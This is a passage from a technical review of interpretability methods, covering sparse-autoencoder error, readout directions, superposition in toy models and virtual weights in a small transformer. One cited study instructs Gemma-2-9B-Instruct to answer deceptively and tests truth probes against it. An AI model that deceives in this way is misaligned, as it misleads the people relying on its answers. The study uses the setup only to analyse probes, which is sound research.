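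Real dictionary errors may be too large for the formula. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) reports a normalised squared error of 0.21 for an SAE on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which would make the error nearly half as long as the activation. One way to check the approximation is to shrink the error to a tenth of its length, which should reduce the KL divergence to a hundredth of its original value. If it doesn't, the formula may still show which directions matter for small errors, but the size of the full effect must be measured by running the model.

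The matrix $J^{\mathsf T}FJ$ also shows how few directions matter for a given prediction. Its effective rank is roughly the number of directions that carry most of its weight. Wang and colleagues calculated this rank for GPT-2 Small, which has 768 dimensions. The median was between 2 and 17 per cent of the dimensions, or about 15 to 130 directions, depending on the layer. In the early and middle layers of two 8-billion-parameter models, the figure was below 0.2 per cent of 4,096 dimensions, although the approximation used there kept only 50 directions. Most directions have almost no effect on the next token, so a small part of the error may account for most of the damage.

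These directions change with the text, because $J$ and $p$ both depend on it. An error that is harmless in one sentence may matter in another, so one should calculate $e^{\mathsf T}J^{\mathsf T}FJe$ separately for each activation before averaging. *The Geometric Wall* (2026) points out that two activations can be close in the ordinary distance that an SAE minimises but far apart in their effect on the prediction, or the reverse.

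Wang and colleagues also tested whether the matrix is useful for changes of practical size. They steered models by adding a vector to an activation to change the form of a verb in the output, and compared steering directions that took the matrix into account with directions that treated every dimension alike. For the same change in verb form, the directions that treated every dimension alike disturbed unrelated tokens more, as measured by KL divergence. The median ratio of this disturbance between the two methods was 1.30 in GPT-2 Small, and 1.79 and 2.45 in the early and middle layers of Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B. In the deepest layers tested in these two larger models, the difference was not significant.

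### Choosing the readout directions

All these measures require a choice of readers. Each candidate captures some of what later layers do with an activation and omits the rest.

| Readout | What the projection measures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Unembedding rows | Direct effect on each token's score | Effects through the layers in between |
| Input weights of a later MLP | Change in each neuron's input | Whether the neuron is active, and what it does to the output |
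| Input weights of a later attention head | Change in what the head compares or copies | How the comparison depends on other tokens |
| Encoder directions of a later dictionary | Change in the input to a learned feature | Features that the dictionary has not learned |
| Gradients | Effect of a small change on a chosen output, by every path | Effects of larger changes |
| Fitted probes | Change in a property that researchers chose | Whether the model uses that direction |

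Unembedding rows are the natural choice of readout directions at the last layer. At earlier layers, projecting the error onto them measures only the part that reaches the output unaltered through the residual stream. The remaining layers also read the error and may amplify, cancel or transform it.

An MLP is the part of a transformer layer that processes each token's activation separately, using many neurons. Each neuron's input weights are an exact readout direction for its input. A shift in this input has no effect if the neuron uses a ReLU and stays below its threshold, and little effect if later components depend little on the neuron's output. The input weights of a group of neurons may also span the whole space, in which case only the gains, not the subspace, are informative.

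Attention heads copy information from one token's position to another's. One set of weights determines what a head copies and gives fixed readout directions. Two other sets determine where it copies from by comparing the activations at the two positions. Here the readout direction for an error at one position depends on the activation at the other, so it differs from text to text.

Normalisation, the rescaling that most language models apply before each layer, complicates every readout taken directly from weights. It divides the activation by a measure of its size and multiplies each coordinate by a learned constant. One can include the constants in the readout direction, but the division depends on the whole activation. For example, if $x = (3, 4)$ and the reader lies along $(1, 0)$, dividing by the activation's length of 5 gives a reading of 0.6. If a reconstruction omits the second coordinate,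 the error $(0, 4)$ is at right angles to the reader, but the reading still rises to 1 because the length falls to 3.

The encoder directions of a later dictionary have the advantage that researchers can often interpret each one. But projecting the error directly onto them ignores how any intervening layers change the error. The dictionary also has its own errors.

Gradients account for normalisation and every path through the network. If a score depends on the final representation through a direction $\beta$, and $J_\ell$ is the Jacobian from layer $\ell$ to that representation, then $J_\ell^{\mathsf T}\beta$ is the readout direction for the score at layer $\ell$. This direction is exact only for very small changes. For example, a neuron just below its threshold has a gradient of zero, even though a moderate error could activate it.

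*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee et al., 2026) provides some evidence of how much a fixed readout would miss. The researchers removed the same SAE feature from the activation after layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B in up to 64 different contexts and recorded how the logits changed each time. If a fixed linear map connected that layer to the output, removing the feature would always shift the logits in the same direction.

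Very few features had effects that pointed consistently in one direction. Only 3 of 239 features associated with operations such as copying a word from the prompt did. For features associated with the country in which a city lies, the figures were 5 of 7,715, 14 of 1,167 and 6 of 1,750 in three types of SAE. Hoang and colleagues used strict criteria, and many features fitted none of their categories, so the other features' effects were not necessarily random. About a third of the country features in two of the SAE types had effects with some simpler structure, usually spanning several directions. Still, at this depth, applying the unembedding directly to an error would be a poor guide to what the error does.

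A probe is a linear classifier fitted to activations to predict some property of the input. Its direction can depend heavily on how researchers fit it. Tiwari and colleagues fitted logistic regression probes for the truth of a statement with different strengths of regularisation, a penalty on large weights. Training accuracy stayed between 98 and 100 per cent, but the probes relied on different SAE features. For each probe, they listed the 30 features with the largest weights and measured the overlap with the unregularised probe's list, which is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The overlap fell from 0.62 with the weakest penalty to 0.07 with the strongest. The alignment index could differ just as much between two equally accurate probes.

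### Comparing a probe direction with the model's behaviour

Tiwari and colleagues then tested whether the features most aligned with a probe are the ones that affect what the model does. They gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct factual statements and told it to answer deceptively about whether each was true or false. They used an existing probe method with no regularisation to set, and it separated true from false statements almost perfectly at layer 20.

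They then ranked the 16,384 features of an SAE at this layer in two ways. The first ranking used the size of the dot product between a feature's decoder vector and the probe direction, which is the virtual weight from the feature to the probe. The second used the gradient of the model's preference for "True" over "False" with respect to the feature's strength. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings, though the expected overlap by chance was 0.61.

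Removing the whole probe direction from the activation flipped the model's answer for 18.1 per cent of statements. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists flipped 12.1 per cent, removing the 16 features most aligned with the probe flipped 6.8 per cent, and removing 16 random features flipped 0.7 per cent. The model always output a valid "True" or "False", so the flips did not come from a general breakdown.

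The model evidently uses the probe direction, but alignment with it is a poor way to find the features responsible. Removing the most aligned features also caused a larger disturbance by the usual measures. It took away 13.9 per cent of the activation's length, compared with 5.7 per cent for the features on both lists, and shifted the probe's reading about three times as much.

Selecting features by gradient alone did no better. In a companion comparison, the 16 features with the highest gradients flipped 5.4 per cent of answers. A set chosen for its actual contribution to the probe's reading, which depends on each feature's activation strength and alignment, flipped 17.6 per cent, almost as many as removing the whole direction.

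Mei and Ma (2026), in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, found something similar for a different kind of change. They fitted linear safety classifiers to SAE features of two models, kept the classifiers fixed, and altered the prompts, for instance by adding irrelevant context. Because the classifiers are linear and fixed, the change in a classifier's score is exactly the sum of each feature's weight times the change in its strength. Features that repeatedly changed in the same direction had an average absolute contribution of 0.240 in Gemma 3 4B and 0.370 in Llama 3.1 8B, against 0.022 in both models for other features with similar weights.

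These results favour projecting the errors that occur over comparing directions alone. The cosine similarity between a decoder vector and a readout does not reflect how often or how strongly that direction is disturbed, whereas $r^{\mathsf T}Mr$ does. The results also mean that a high alignment index for a fitted probe is weak evidence of harm until an intervention shows that the model's behaviour changes. It is unclear how far the probe study generalises, because its main results come from one model, one layer, one SAE and one task. The effect was also lopsided, with 86 of the 90 flipped answers in one breakdown changing from "True" to "False".

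### Very large activation components

A few coordinates of a language model's activations can take enormous values, especially at the first token of a text. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that as a result, a single principal component held between 70 and 99.9 per cent of the activation variance in the middle layers of ten models.

A dominant component distorts the most common measure of an SAE's quality, the fraction of variance it explains. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the SAEs explained 99.96 per cent of the total variance but only 67 per cent of the variance outside the dominant component. They reconstructed that component almost perfectly, which hid their much poorer performance on everything else.

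The alignment index is less vulnerable because it compares error with other error, not with the variance of the activations. Less than 0.3 per cent of the total error in these SAEs lay along the dominant component, so it did not dominate $\operatorname{tr}(M)$. However, if the error were spread evenly over all 768 dimensions, each would have only 0.13 per cent. A share of 0.3 per cent would therefore give an index of 2.3 along the dominant component, which alone could raise the index for readers that respond strongly to it.

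The same problem arises when the error is compared with random perturbations that have the directional spread of real activations. In the worst affected models, these perturbations would lie almost entirely along the dominant component, where the SAE leaves hardly any error. A few tokens with much longer errors than the rest can also distort $M$, because $M$ averages squared lengths.

Delisle and Tan remove the dominant component before training the SAE and add it back to the reconstruction. To measure errors, one can similarly project the component out of the errors, the readers and the random perturbations, and report the error along it separately. Leaving out the first token is simpler but does not always work. It reduced the component's share of the variance from 97 to 3 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B, but in Qwen-2.5-7B the share was still 99.7 per cent.

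Large components also make it risky to judge an SAE by the alignment of individual decoder vectors. Delisle and Tan found that SAEs trained from different random starting points often rebuilt the dominant component from different sets of features, whose other components cancelled out. In GPT-2, on average, 47 of the 50 features whose removal most harmed the model had no match in another training run. Removing one such feature disturbs the cancellation, so its overlap with a readout may be a poor guide to the error the complete SAE leaves.

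### Interference and nonlinear readers

Projections onto a direction describe what a linear reader receives, but a nonlinear reader can sometimes extract more information. Weimar, Rachbauer and colleagues (2025) give a simple case in *Fisher Information Flow in Artificial Neural Networks*. If a quantity changes only the spread of responses, not their average, linear Fisher information is zero even though the responses contain information about the quantity.

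One study trained a network to estimate the position of a shape in very noisy camera images, and measured the information about that position in each layer. Linear Fisher information is only a lower bound on this information, so the study passed each layer's activity through random nonlinear functions into more dimensions. A linear decoder could usually extract more information afterwards. The functions had added no information, but had put more of it into a form that a linear decoder could use.

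The camera noise in that experiment was random, but interference is completely determined by the strengths of the other features. A reader that could compute those strengths could subtract their contributions. Even a ReLU can remove interference that no linear reader along the same direction could avoid, as in the example with three features in a plane.

No readout can remove the noise caused by differential correlations. Interference is impossible to remove only if two different sets of feature strengths give the same activation. For example, when feature one is active at 1 and features two and three at 0.5, the activation can equal that of feature one alone at 0.5. If features are sparse, such combinations are rare, and a readout that selects the set with the fewest active features will usually be right. A high alignment index can therefore overstate how much interference harms a trained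 network.

A nonlinear reader might also correct some dictionary errors, but only by chance, because the network was not trained on them. For example, a threshold that removes small false readings caused by interference may also remove small dictionary errors.

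## What toy models predict about interference along a readout

In a toy model, researchers choose the features themselves and can calculate exactly what each readout receives. Elhage and colleagues trained such models in their 2022 study of superposition. The network takes a list $a$ of $n$ feature strengths, compresses it into an activation $x$ with only $m$ dimensions, and tries to recover the strengths:

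$$x = Wa, \qquad a' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\mathsf T}x + b) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\mathsf T}Wa + b)$$

Column $i$ of $W$ is both the write direction and the readout direction of feature $i$. The matrix $W^{\mathsf T}W$ therefore contains every virtual weight in the model, with the signals on the diagonal and the interference elsewhere. In the training data, each feature's strength is usually zero and otherwise falls anywhere between 0 and 1, independently of the others. Training minimises the squared error of the recovered strengths, weighted by each feature's importance.

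Without the ReLU, the network gives the $m$ most important features perpendicular directions and does not represent the rest, because the interference from an extra feature would outweigh the benefit of representing it. With the ReLU, it does the same when features are often active, but stores more than $m$ when features are sparse enough. With two dimensions and five equally important features, each active 5 per cent of the time, the write directions form a regular pentagon.

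### Interference from evenly spread features

For arrangements as regular as the pentagon, we can calculate the alignment index of the interference directly. Suppose the $n$ write directions have length 1 and the strengths are independent with equal variance $v$. Suppose also that the directions form a tight frame, which means that they spread evenly over the space:

$$\sum_j d_j d_j^{\mathsf T} = \frac{n}{m} I$$

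If feature $i$ stays fixed while the others vary, the covariance of the activation is

$$\Sigma_i = v\sum_{j \neq i} d_j d_j^{\mathsf T} = v\left[\frac{n}{m}I - d_i d_i^{\mathsf T}\right]$$

The variance along $d_i$ is $v(n-m)/m$. The total variance is $v(n-1)$, or $v(n-1)/m$ per dimension. Dividing the first by the last gives the alignment index:

$$A(d_i) = \frac{n-m}{n-1}$$

We derived this formula for this reference, though each step is standard algebra. It uses the covariance, which excludes the average, because a network trained with interference can learn a bias that cancels the constant part. By contrast, the index for dictionary error includes the average error.

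The index is 0.75 for the pentagon and 0.875 for 16,000 features in 2,000 dimensions, and it approaches 1 when features greatly outnumber dimensions. Interference from evenly spread features therefore never concentrates along a feature's own readout. The covariance has the form $\Sigma_0 + \varepsilon f'f'^{\mathsf T}$ of differential correlations, with $d_i$ in place of $f'$, but here $\varepsilon = -v$. All $n$ features together would give equal noise in every direction, and holding feature $i$ fixed removes some of the noise along $d_i$, where differential correlations would add it.

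Such interference can still be a serious problem for a linear reader. The linear Fisher information about the strength of feature $i$ is $m/[v(n-m)]$, and no other readout direction gives more. In the pentagon, the variance of the interference is 1.5 times the signal's variance, $v$. Sparsity limits the interference by keeping $v$ small. If each feature is active 5 per cent of the time, $v$ is about 0.016, and the interference has a standard deviation of about 0.16, against a signal of up to 1.

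Linear readers do best when feature directions are spread evenly. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) proves that unit-length directions, each read along itself, have the smallest possible total squared overlap only if they form a tight frame, so any other arrangement has a higher average index. Using readout directions that differ from the write directions cannot lower this minimum, once each reading is rescaled so that its signal is 1.

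Random directions come very close to this minimum too. Borobia and colleagues generated seven random sets matched in size to real dictionaries, and the interference under the best linear readouts was at most 0.05 per cent above the minimum. Being near the minimum therefore does not show that training has arranged the features well. They also examined 40 published decoder matrices, 24 of them from SAEs, and found interference between 0.6 and 20 per cent above the minimum. For SAEs trained on a copy of a model with random weights, the excess was below 0.7 per cent, so most of the excess must come from what the model learned. Judged by their directions alone, learned dictionaries are not far from an even spread, but these figures ignore how often and how strongly features are active.

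A trained toy model may contain several tight frames instead of one. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) proves that when the toy model's capacity is full, its features divide into groups, each forming a tight frame in its own subspace. In the paper's illustration, "rock", "paper" and "scissors" form a triangle in a plane, while "heads" and "tails" point in opposite directions along a third axis. Features interfere only within their own group. With equal variances, the formula for the covariance gives an index of 0.375 for the three hand signs and 0.75 for the two sides of the coin. Both are below 1, as is the 0.5 it would give if all five directions were spread evenly.

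### What a ReLU and a bias remove

The variance counts positive and negative interference equally, but a ReLU sets negative readings to zero. In the pentagon, each feature has two neighbours at 72 degrees and two more distant features at 144 degrees. If the feature itself is absent and one of the others is active at strength 1, the reading is +0.309 for a neighbour and −0.809 for a distant feature. The two distant features contribute 87 per cent of the squared overlap, so most of the interference variance has no effect on the output when only one feature is active. At 5 per cent activity, exactly one feature is active in about 90 per cent of the inputs that have any active features.

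A bias of −0.31 would also remove the positive readings, but it would reduce the signal of a fully active feature from 1 to 0.69 and erase any feature with a strength below 0.31. Lengthening the write directions can restore the full signal, but this also amplifies the interference, so the bias has to grow to about −0.45. The output is then correct at strengths of 0 and 1, but a strength of 0.5 comes out as 0.28. Elhage and colleagues found that training led to a compromise, with a slight negative bias and somewhat longer write directions.

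Opposite pairs are a clearer example of how little an average can reveal. In a model with 400 available features and 30 dimensions, the network stored features in pairs with exactly opposite directions, so the number of dimensions per learned feature stayed at one half over a wide range of sparsity. If all 60 learned features are paired in this way, the index is 30/59, or about 0.51. Yet an increase in feature $i$'s partner changes the activation exactly as an equal decrease in feature $i$ would. If only the partner is active, the reading is negative, which no strength of feature $i$ could produce, and the ReLU removes it. But if feature $i$ is active at 0.8 and its partner at 0.5, the activation is the same as if feature $i$ were active alone at 0.3, so no reader can distinguish the two cases and correct the error.

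Interference between paired features is the toy model's closest counterpart to noise that looks like a change in the stimulus. It is usually harmless because the two features are rarely active together. If each is independently active on 5 per cent of inputs, both are active on 1 input in 400.

### Small errors on many readers and large errors on a few

Larger models have more features active at once, and the interference from these features adds up. Suppose 50 features are active at strength 1 in a model with 768 dimensions, and all directions are random. The overlap between each active feature's direction and another feature's readout is typically about 0.036, and the total disturbance along that readout is typically $\sqrt{50/768}$, or about 0.26.

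The effect of this disturbance depends on how the reading is used. Suppose that each reader detects whether its feature is present by comparing the reading with a threshold of 0.5. The disturbance is roughly normally distributed, so it exceeds 0.5 in about 2.5 per cent of cases. With 10,000 absent features, this produces about 250 false reports, five times the number of features actually present. If only 10 features are active, interference power falls fivefold, which reduces the typical disturbance to 0.11 and the expected number of false reports to less than 0.1.

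If $K$ features are active, the chance that a reader makes a mistake falls roughly as $e^{-m/(8K)}$. For all $N$ readers to be correct, the number of dimensions $m$ must exceed about $8K\ln N$. *The Ball and the Box* (2026), a theoretical study of threshold circuits in superposition, gives the same condition for reading a layer's outputs when each has its own random direction. With 10,000 readers and 768 dimensions, this condition allows about 10 active features. The number of features in the dictionary matters much less because it enters only through its logarithm.

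*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) defines a tolerable error for features that are either present or absent. Features are $\varepsilon$-linearly represented if each has a readout whose error is below $\varepsilon$ on every input. The toy model's training objective is looser, because it only requires the squared error, summed over features and averaged over inputs, to be small. A hundred readouts with an error of 0.1 each have the same total squared error as one readout with an error of 1. If a threshold of 0.5 decides whether a feature is present, only the error of 1 changes a decision.

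Errors also have to be small for later layers to combine features. Suppose a present feature can give any reading from 0.51 to 1, and an absent one any reading from 0 to 0.49. A threshold at 0.5 always classifies a single feature correctly. But a component that adds two features' readings to detect whether both are present will sometimes fail, because one present and one absent feature can add up to 1.49, while two present features may add up to only 1.02. Hänni and colleagues prove that in some cases of this kind, even a further layer of neurons cannot make the combination linearly readable. Shi and colleagues also note that a code can preserve its inputs without computing anything from them.

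If the errors are small, a network can compute many more combinations of features than it has neurons. Hänni and colleagues construct a layer that detects every pair of features present together. Each neuron is connected to a random subset of the features and responds if at least two of them are present. The average response of all the neurons connected to both features in a pair indicates whether that pair is present. Suppose there are 100 such neurons and only one of the two features is present. If five neurons still respond with a value of 1 because an unrelated feature in their subset is also present, the average is 0.05, well below the value of 1 for a real pair. Hänni and colleagues also show that all pairs can be read in a similar way from a sufficiently wide layer with random weights, so the ability does not depend on a very particular arrangement.

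Small errors would still build up over many layers unless something removed them. Hänni and colleagues add error-correcting layers that let a deep network emulate a circuit considerably wider than itself. Two ReLUs can clean up a reading $z$. For example, the function $2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z-0.25) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z-0.75)$ turns every reading below 0.25 into 0 and every reading above 0.75 into 1. This works only because the feature is binary. If its strength carries information, flattening the reading destroys some of it. The theory also assumes that few features are present at once, and its results describe how network size grows in the limit, so they do not establish how much error a particular language model can tolerate.

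A training objective that penalizes concentrated errors can greatly change how features are arranged. Borobia and colleagues trained 400 small networks, some with the usual squared loss and others with a fourth-power loss. Under the fourth-power loss, one error of 1 adds as much to the loss as 10,000 errors of 0.1, compared with 100 under the squared loss. Interference under the best linear readouts was 19 to 32 times the theoretical minimum with the squared loss, but within 0.02 per cent of the minimum with the fourth-power loss.

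They also calculated how many features can be active at once before some feature becomes impossible to recover with any linear threshold. This limit was 1 for the squared loss. For the fourth-power loss, it rose from about 4 in the narrowest networks to about 10 in the widest, which had 400 dimensions. In the 40 published decoder matrices, the limit was 4 to 40 active features lower than for random directions. These limits describe worst cases, which may seldom occur in practice, and the networks were all trained on one family of tasks.

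### Inputs chosen to cause interference

An adversary can produce the worst case by activating the features that interfere with a chosen readout. Elhage and colleagues searched for the most damaging change to the toy model's input, limiting the change to at most a tenth of the average input's length. The model's vulnerability to such changes more than tripled as superposition formed and closely followed the number of features per dimension.

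The tight-frame calculation suggests why interference can be close to isotropic on ordinary inputs and still leave the network open to attack. The reading of feature $i$ responds to the input through row $i$ of $W^{\mathsf T}W$, whose squared length is $n/m$. Superposition therefore multiplies the largest squared shift that an input change of a given length can cause by the same factor.

In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) trained toy models with 100 features and 20 dimensions on a mixture of ordinary and attacked inputs. These networks stored fewer features than normally trained ones, and the features they dropped tended to have more harmful interference. In one experiment, 70 of the features were 30 times weaker than the other 30, and the network dropped exactly those 70. This is less surprising given the size of the attack, which the strong features set at roughly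 1, while the weak features never exceeded 0.2.

### When features are correlated

So far, the features have been independent, but in real text they are not. For example, "Christmas" and "December" often occur together, so the strength of one carries information about the other.

Correlation changes $f'$, the direction of the signal itself. If the features are independent, the average activation moves along $d_i$ when feature $i$ becomes stronger. If they are correlated, other features change as well, and the best straight-line approximation is

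$$f'_i = d_i + \sum_{j \neq i} \beta_{ij}\,d_j, \qquad \beta_{ij} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(a_i, a_j)}{\mathrm{Var}(a_i)}$$

Suppose the two write directions are 60 degrees apart, $d_1 = (1, 0)$ and $d_2 = (0.5, 0.87)$, and both strengths have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.5. When the first feature rises by 1, the second rises by 0.5 on average. The average activation then moves by $(1.25, 0.43)$, about 19 degrees away from $d_1$, and the reading along $d_1$ rises by 1.25. A quarter of the interference variance is predictable from the first feature and adds to its signal, while the remaining three quarters behaves like noise.

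There are thus two signal directions. The write direction $d_i$ describes what happens if someone changes feature $i$ alone, while $f'_i$ describes what usually happens in the data when feature $i$ changes. One has to choose between them to decide whether interference looks like a real change in a feature. An alignment index that counts all interference as noise will overstate the damage interference does.

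Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, studied this effect with real word statistics. They took the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, leaving out very common function words. Each word is a feature, with a strength of 1 if it appears in a passage and 0 if it doesn't. They then trained the 2022 toy model to compress and recover each passage's list of 0s and 1s.

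The simplest case has two features that are always equally strong and share one dimension. If both have a write direction of $1/\sqrt{2}$, the reading for the first is $\tfrac{1}{2}a_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}a_2$, which equals $a_1$. Half of this correct reading is signal and half is interference. More generally, if the strengths vary in no more than $m$ independent ways, a linear network can recover them perfectly with $W^{\mathsf T}W = P$, where $P$ is the projection onto the directions in which they vary. The interference in the reading of feature $i$ is then $(1 - P_{ii})\,a_i$, which is proportional to the signal. Prieto and colleagues call this linear superposition. Feature strengths in real text only approximately meet this condition, and the leftover variation still behaves like noise.

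In the trained network, the word "December" contributed to the recovery of "Christmas", while the contributions of all twelve months together almost cancelled out. A linear decoder recovered the months with an average $R^2$ of 0.98, although no month's direction was perpendicular to the others. The recovery of words connected with the Beatles depended even more on context. The network recovered "Beatles" and the band members' surnames with an $R^2$ above 0.5 in real passages, but close to zero when each word appeared alone. In 81 per cent of the test passages containing "Beatles", the other words improved its recovery.

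The Beatles example also shows how interference can mislead. A passage that names the band members without mentioning the Beatles raises the reading for "Beatles", just as the word itself would. In the trained network, the negative bias and the ReLU suppressed these false readings. In text with unusual combinations of words, the same interference would no longer be reliable evidence.

Linear superposition was more prominent in models with fewer dimensions or with weight decay, a training penalty on large weights. Storing $n$ features along nearly unit-length directions requires a total squared weight of about $n$, whereas projecting them onto $m$ dimensions requires only $m$. In a model with 800 dimensions, the 522 most frequent words met the test for linear superposition at an $R^2$ threshold of 0.5, and another 4,073 words could be recovered that well only with a nonlinearity.

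Elhage and colleagues experimented with correlated features in 2022, and their networks behaved differently. The networks tended to give correlated features perpendicular directions when there was enough room, place them side by side when there was less, and merge them into a single direction when there was less still. Features that were never active together tended to receive opposing directions. Prieto and colleagues attribute the difference to the data. The earlier experiments linked features in small groups, which left substantial variation in every direction, while word counts have many overlapping correlations that a few directions can summarise.

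Ivanov and colleagues distinguish incidental interference, between features that share dimensions only to save space, from structural interference, which reflects a real relationship such as the order of the days of the week. Removing structural interference would also remove information about that relationship.

### Measuring overlap together with joint activity

The effective interference of Costa and Tolooshams combines the overlap of two dictionary features with how often and how strongly they are active together. If their strengths are $z_i$ and $z_j$, it is

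$$I_{ij} = (d_i \cdot d_j)\,\mathbb{E}[z_i z_j] $$

If the strengths are similar, a pair of features with an overlap of 0.5 that is active together on 0.1 per cent of inputs has lower effective interference than a pair with an overlap of 0.05 that is active together on 5 per cent.

The effective interferences, summed over all pairs, give the difference between the average squared length of the reconstruction and what the features would contribute separately. They therefore measure how the parts of a reconstruction combine, not how much a reader is disturbed. The product $z_i z_j$ is zero whenever either feature is inactive, so the measure leaves out false readings for absent features, which are the main problem in the pentagon. It also gives the same value to frequent weak interactions and rare strong ones, although only the strong ones may cross a threshold. Costa and Tolooshams therefore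 recommend looking at the three factors separately.

SAEs with 16,384 features were trained on activations from layer 8 of Pythia-160M, a small language model. During training, the squared overlap between all pairs of decoder vectors increased, but the squared effective interference fell from an early peak. The SAEs had reduced overlap mainly between features that were active together. With a measure based on directions alone, interference would have appeared to rise.

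SAEs with separate encoder and decoder directions still had a large amount of interference. Its positive and negative parts together came to 40 to 50 per cent of the reconstruction's average squared length, with a net positive contribution of 15 to 25 per cent. But when two features were often and strongly active together, the encoder had learned to read each one along a direction whose dot product with the other's decoder vector was close to zero.

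In SAEs that used the same direction for both purposes, a learned bias cancelled the average interference on inputs where the feature was active, but could not cancel the variation between those inputs. These experiments concern features learned by an SAE and do not establish how the language model's own features interact.

### Telling useful weights from interference

Correlated features make it harder to say which connections a network needs. Olah and colleagues approached this by treating the 2022 toy model as a small circuit whose task is to copy each feature from input to output. The ideal circuit connects each feature only to itself. The compressed network has virtual weights $U = W^{\mathsf T}W$, many of which connect unrelated features.

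There are two proposed definitions of interference weights. The first uses a hypothetical larger network with a separate dimension for every feature, which starts with the weights $U$ and continues training. The interference weights are the difference between $U$ and the ideal weights this network reaches. The second definition is based on how much the loss rises when a single virtual weight is deleted. A weight is real if deleting it makes the loss noticeably worse, and is interference otherwise.

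The two definitions can give different results for the same weight. In the pentagon, the weight of −0.809 between two distant features is far from the ideal value of zero, but deleting it changes nothing when only one feature is active, because the ReLU already removes its effect. The first definition can also count changes unrelated to interference, since a larger network may learn connections that the smaller one did not learn.

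Olah and colleagues then trained two networks from different random starting points, each with 100 features in 20 dimensions and each feature active 2 per cent of the time. They plotted every virtual weight in one network against the same weight in the other. The real weights were clearly positive in both networks, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. Both networks were deliberately undertrained, which made them look more like a real language model. With longer training, the real weights matched perfectly across the two networks. The interference weights became more regular but still did not match.

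We would expect this if the placement of independent features is largely arbitrary. Two features overlap because of where training happened to put them, and another run would put them elsewhere. But comparing runs would not identify all interference, because correlations in the data can produce the same overlaps every time. In a further experiment, the features were split into two sets of 100, and only one set was active at a time. Weights between the sets varied more than weights within them and included very large negative values, so the largest overlaps were between features that could never interfere with each other.

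When features were extremely sparse, each active only 0.1 per cent of the time, the network avoided concentrated errors. The feature directions formed no obvious geometric pattern, but no interference weight exceeded a certain size, plausibly because a single bias can remove every false reading up to that size.

In these simple models, the real weights stand out because they are large. A harder model, with 128 features in 16 dimensions, has to compute combinations of features instead of copying them, and uses different directions for writing and reading. Olah and colleagues had to choose its task carefully to make the comparison informative. In this model, real and interference weights overlap in size, so discarding small weights would remove some useful connections and keep some useless ones.

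Both definitions also take a lot of computation to apply, since a dictionary with ten million features has a hundred trillion virtual weights. Olah and colleagues tested substitutes that need less computation, such as the size of a weight, how often it has an effect and how large its average effect is. The substitutes looked much more promising when judged by how much of the useful effect on the loss they retained than by how many real weights they found. Olah and colleagues describe all of the note's results as preliminary and ask readers to place low confidence in them.

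## How much interference reaches the output of a trained model

Nobody knows in advance which connections a trained language model's task requires, so researchers have to judge each connection by its effect on the output. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) did this in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, using a transformer small enough to write out every virtual weight. They identify interference weights by their effect on the loss, which is the second of two definitions that Olah and colleagues tried on toy models.

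### A transformer written out as virtual weights

The transformer has one layer, four attention heads, an MLP of 1,024 neurons and a 256-dimensional residual stream. It has 2.9 million parameters and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. It was trained on about 98 million tokens of English text and computer code to predict the next token. It has no normalisation, so every linear path through it is a fixed product of matrices.

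Turner and colleagues fitted a transcoder to the MLP to obtain interpretable features. A transcoder is a sparse dictionary like an SAE, but it predicts the MLP's output from the MLP's input instead of reconstructing its own input. They then calculated the virtual weights between tokens, text positions, the 4,096 transcoder features and the output logits. Some of these weights connect a token directly to a logit or a feature, others pass through an attention head, and a third group determines where each head attends. There are about 331 million virtual weights, more than a hundred times the number of parameters.

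The direct weights from tokens and positions to logits form a table of 5,120 by 4,096 entries, or about 21 million. Training cannot set these weights independently, because the table's rank is at most 256, the number of dimensions in the residual stream. A large entry may therefore be a by-product of other entries that the model needs.

### Effectiveness and helpfulness

A weight's effectiveness is an estimate of how far the output probabilities would move, in KL divergence, if someone removed that weight alone. It uses the quadratic approximation described earlier. For a weight $w$ from a source of strength $s$ to the logit of token $j$, it simplifies to

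$$\text{effectiveness} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,w^2\,\mathbb{E}\left[s^2\,p_j(1-p_j)\right]$$

where $p_j$ is the probability that the model gives to token $j$. Turner and colleagues averaged this over about 537 million tokens of text.

In the formula, the product $w^2\,\mathbb{E}[s^2]$ is the power that the source contributes along the readout direction, which the numerator of the alignment index measures. A purely geometric measure leaves out the other factor, $p_j(1-p_j)$, which depends on the rest of the model. Suppose a source has one weight to a token with probability 0.3 and another, twice as large, to a token with probability 0.001. The larger weight contributes four times the power along its readout, but its effect on the output is about 50 times smaller.

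Helpfulness is the average rise in next-token loss when the weight is removed, so it is negative for a harmful weight. For a weight to a logit, removal changes the loss on a single token by

$$\Delta\ell = \ln\left(1 - p_j(1 - e^{-sw})\right) + \begin{cases} sw & \text{if token } j \text{ comes next} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If $sw = 1$ and $p_j = 0.01$, removing the weight raises the loss by 0.99 when token $j$ comes next and lowers it by 0.006 when another token does. The weight is therefore helpful if token $j$ comes next in more than about 0.6 per cent of such cases. Most weights help on some tokens and hurt on others, and Turner and colleagues needed up to a billion tokens to determine whether a weight helps or hurts on average. For weights that do not lead directly to a logit, measuring helpfulness takes so much computation that they did it only for samples.

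### The largest weight from "IN"

The model can complete the word ACETYLCHOLINE by predicting "E" after the token "IN". Each candidate token's logit is the sum of contributions from three paths: the direct path from the current token and its position, the attention heads, and the MLP. The direct path gives its largest contribution to "Mrs", the attention heads to "ely", and the MLP to "ATION", but "E" has the highest logit because all three paths give it a fairly high score.

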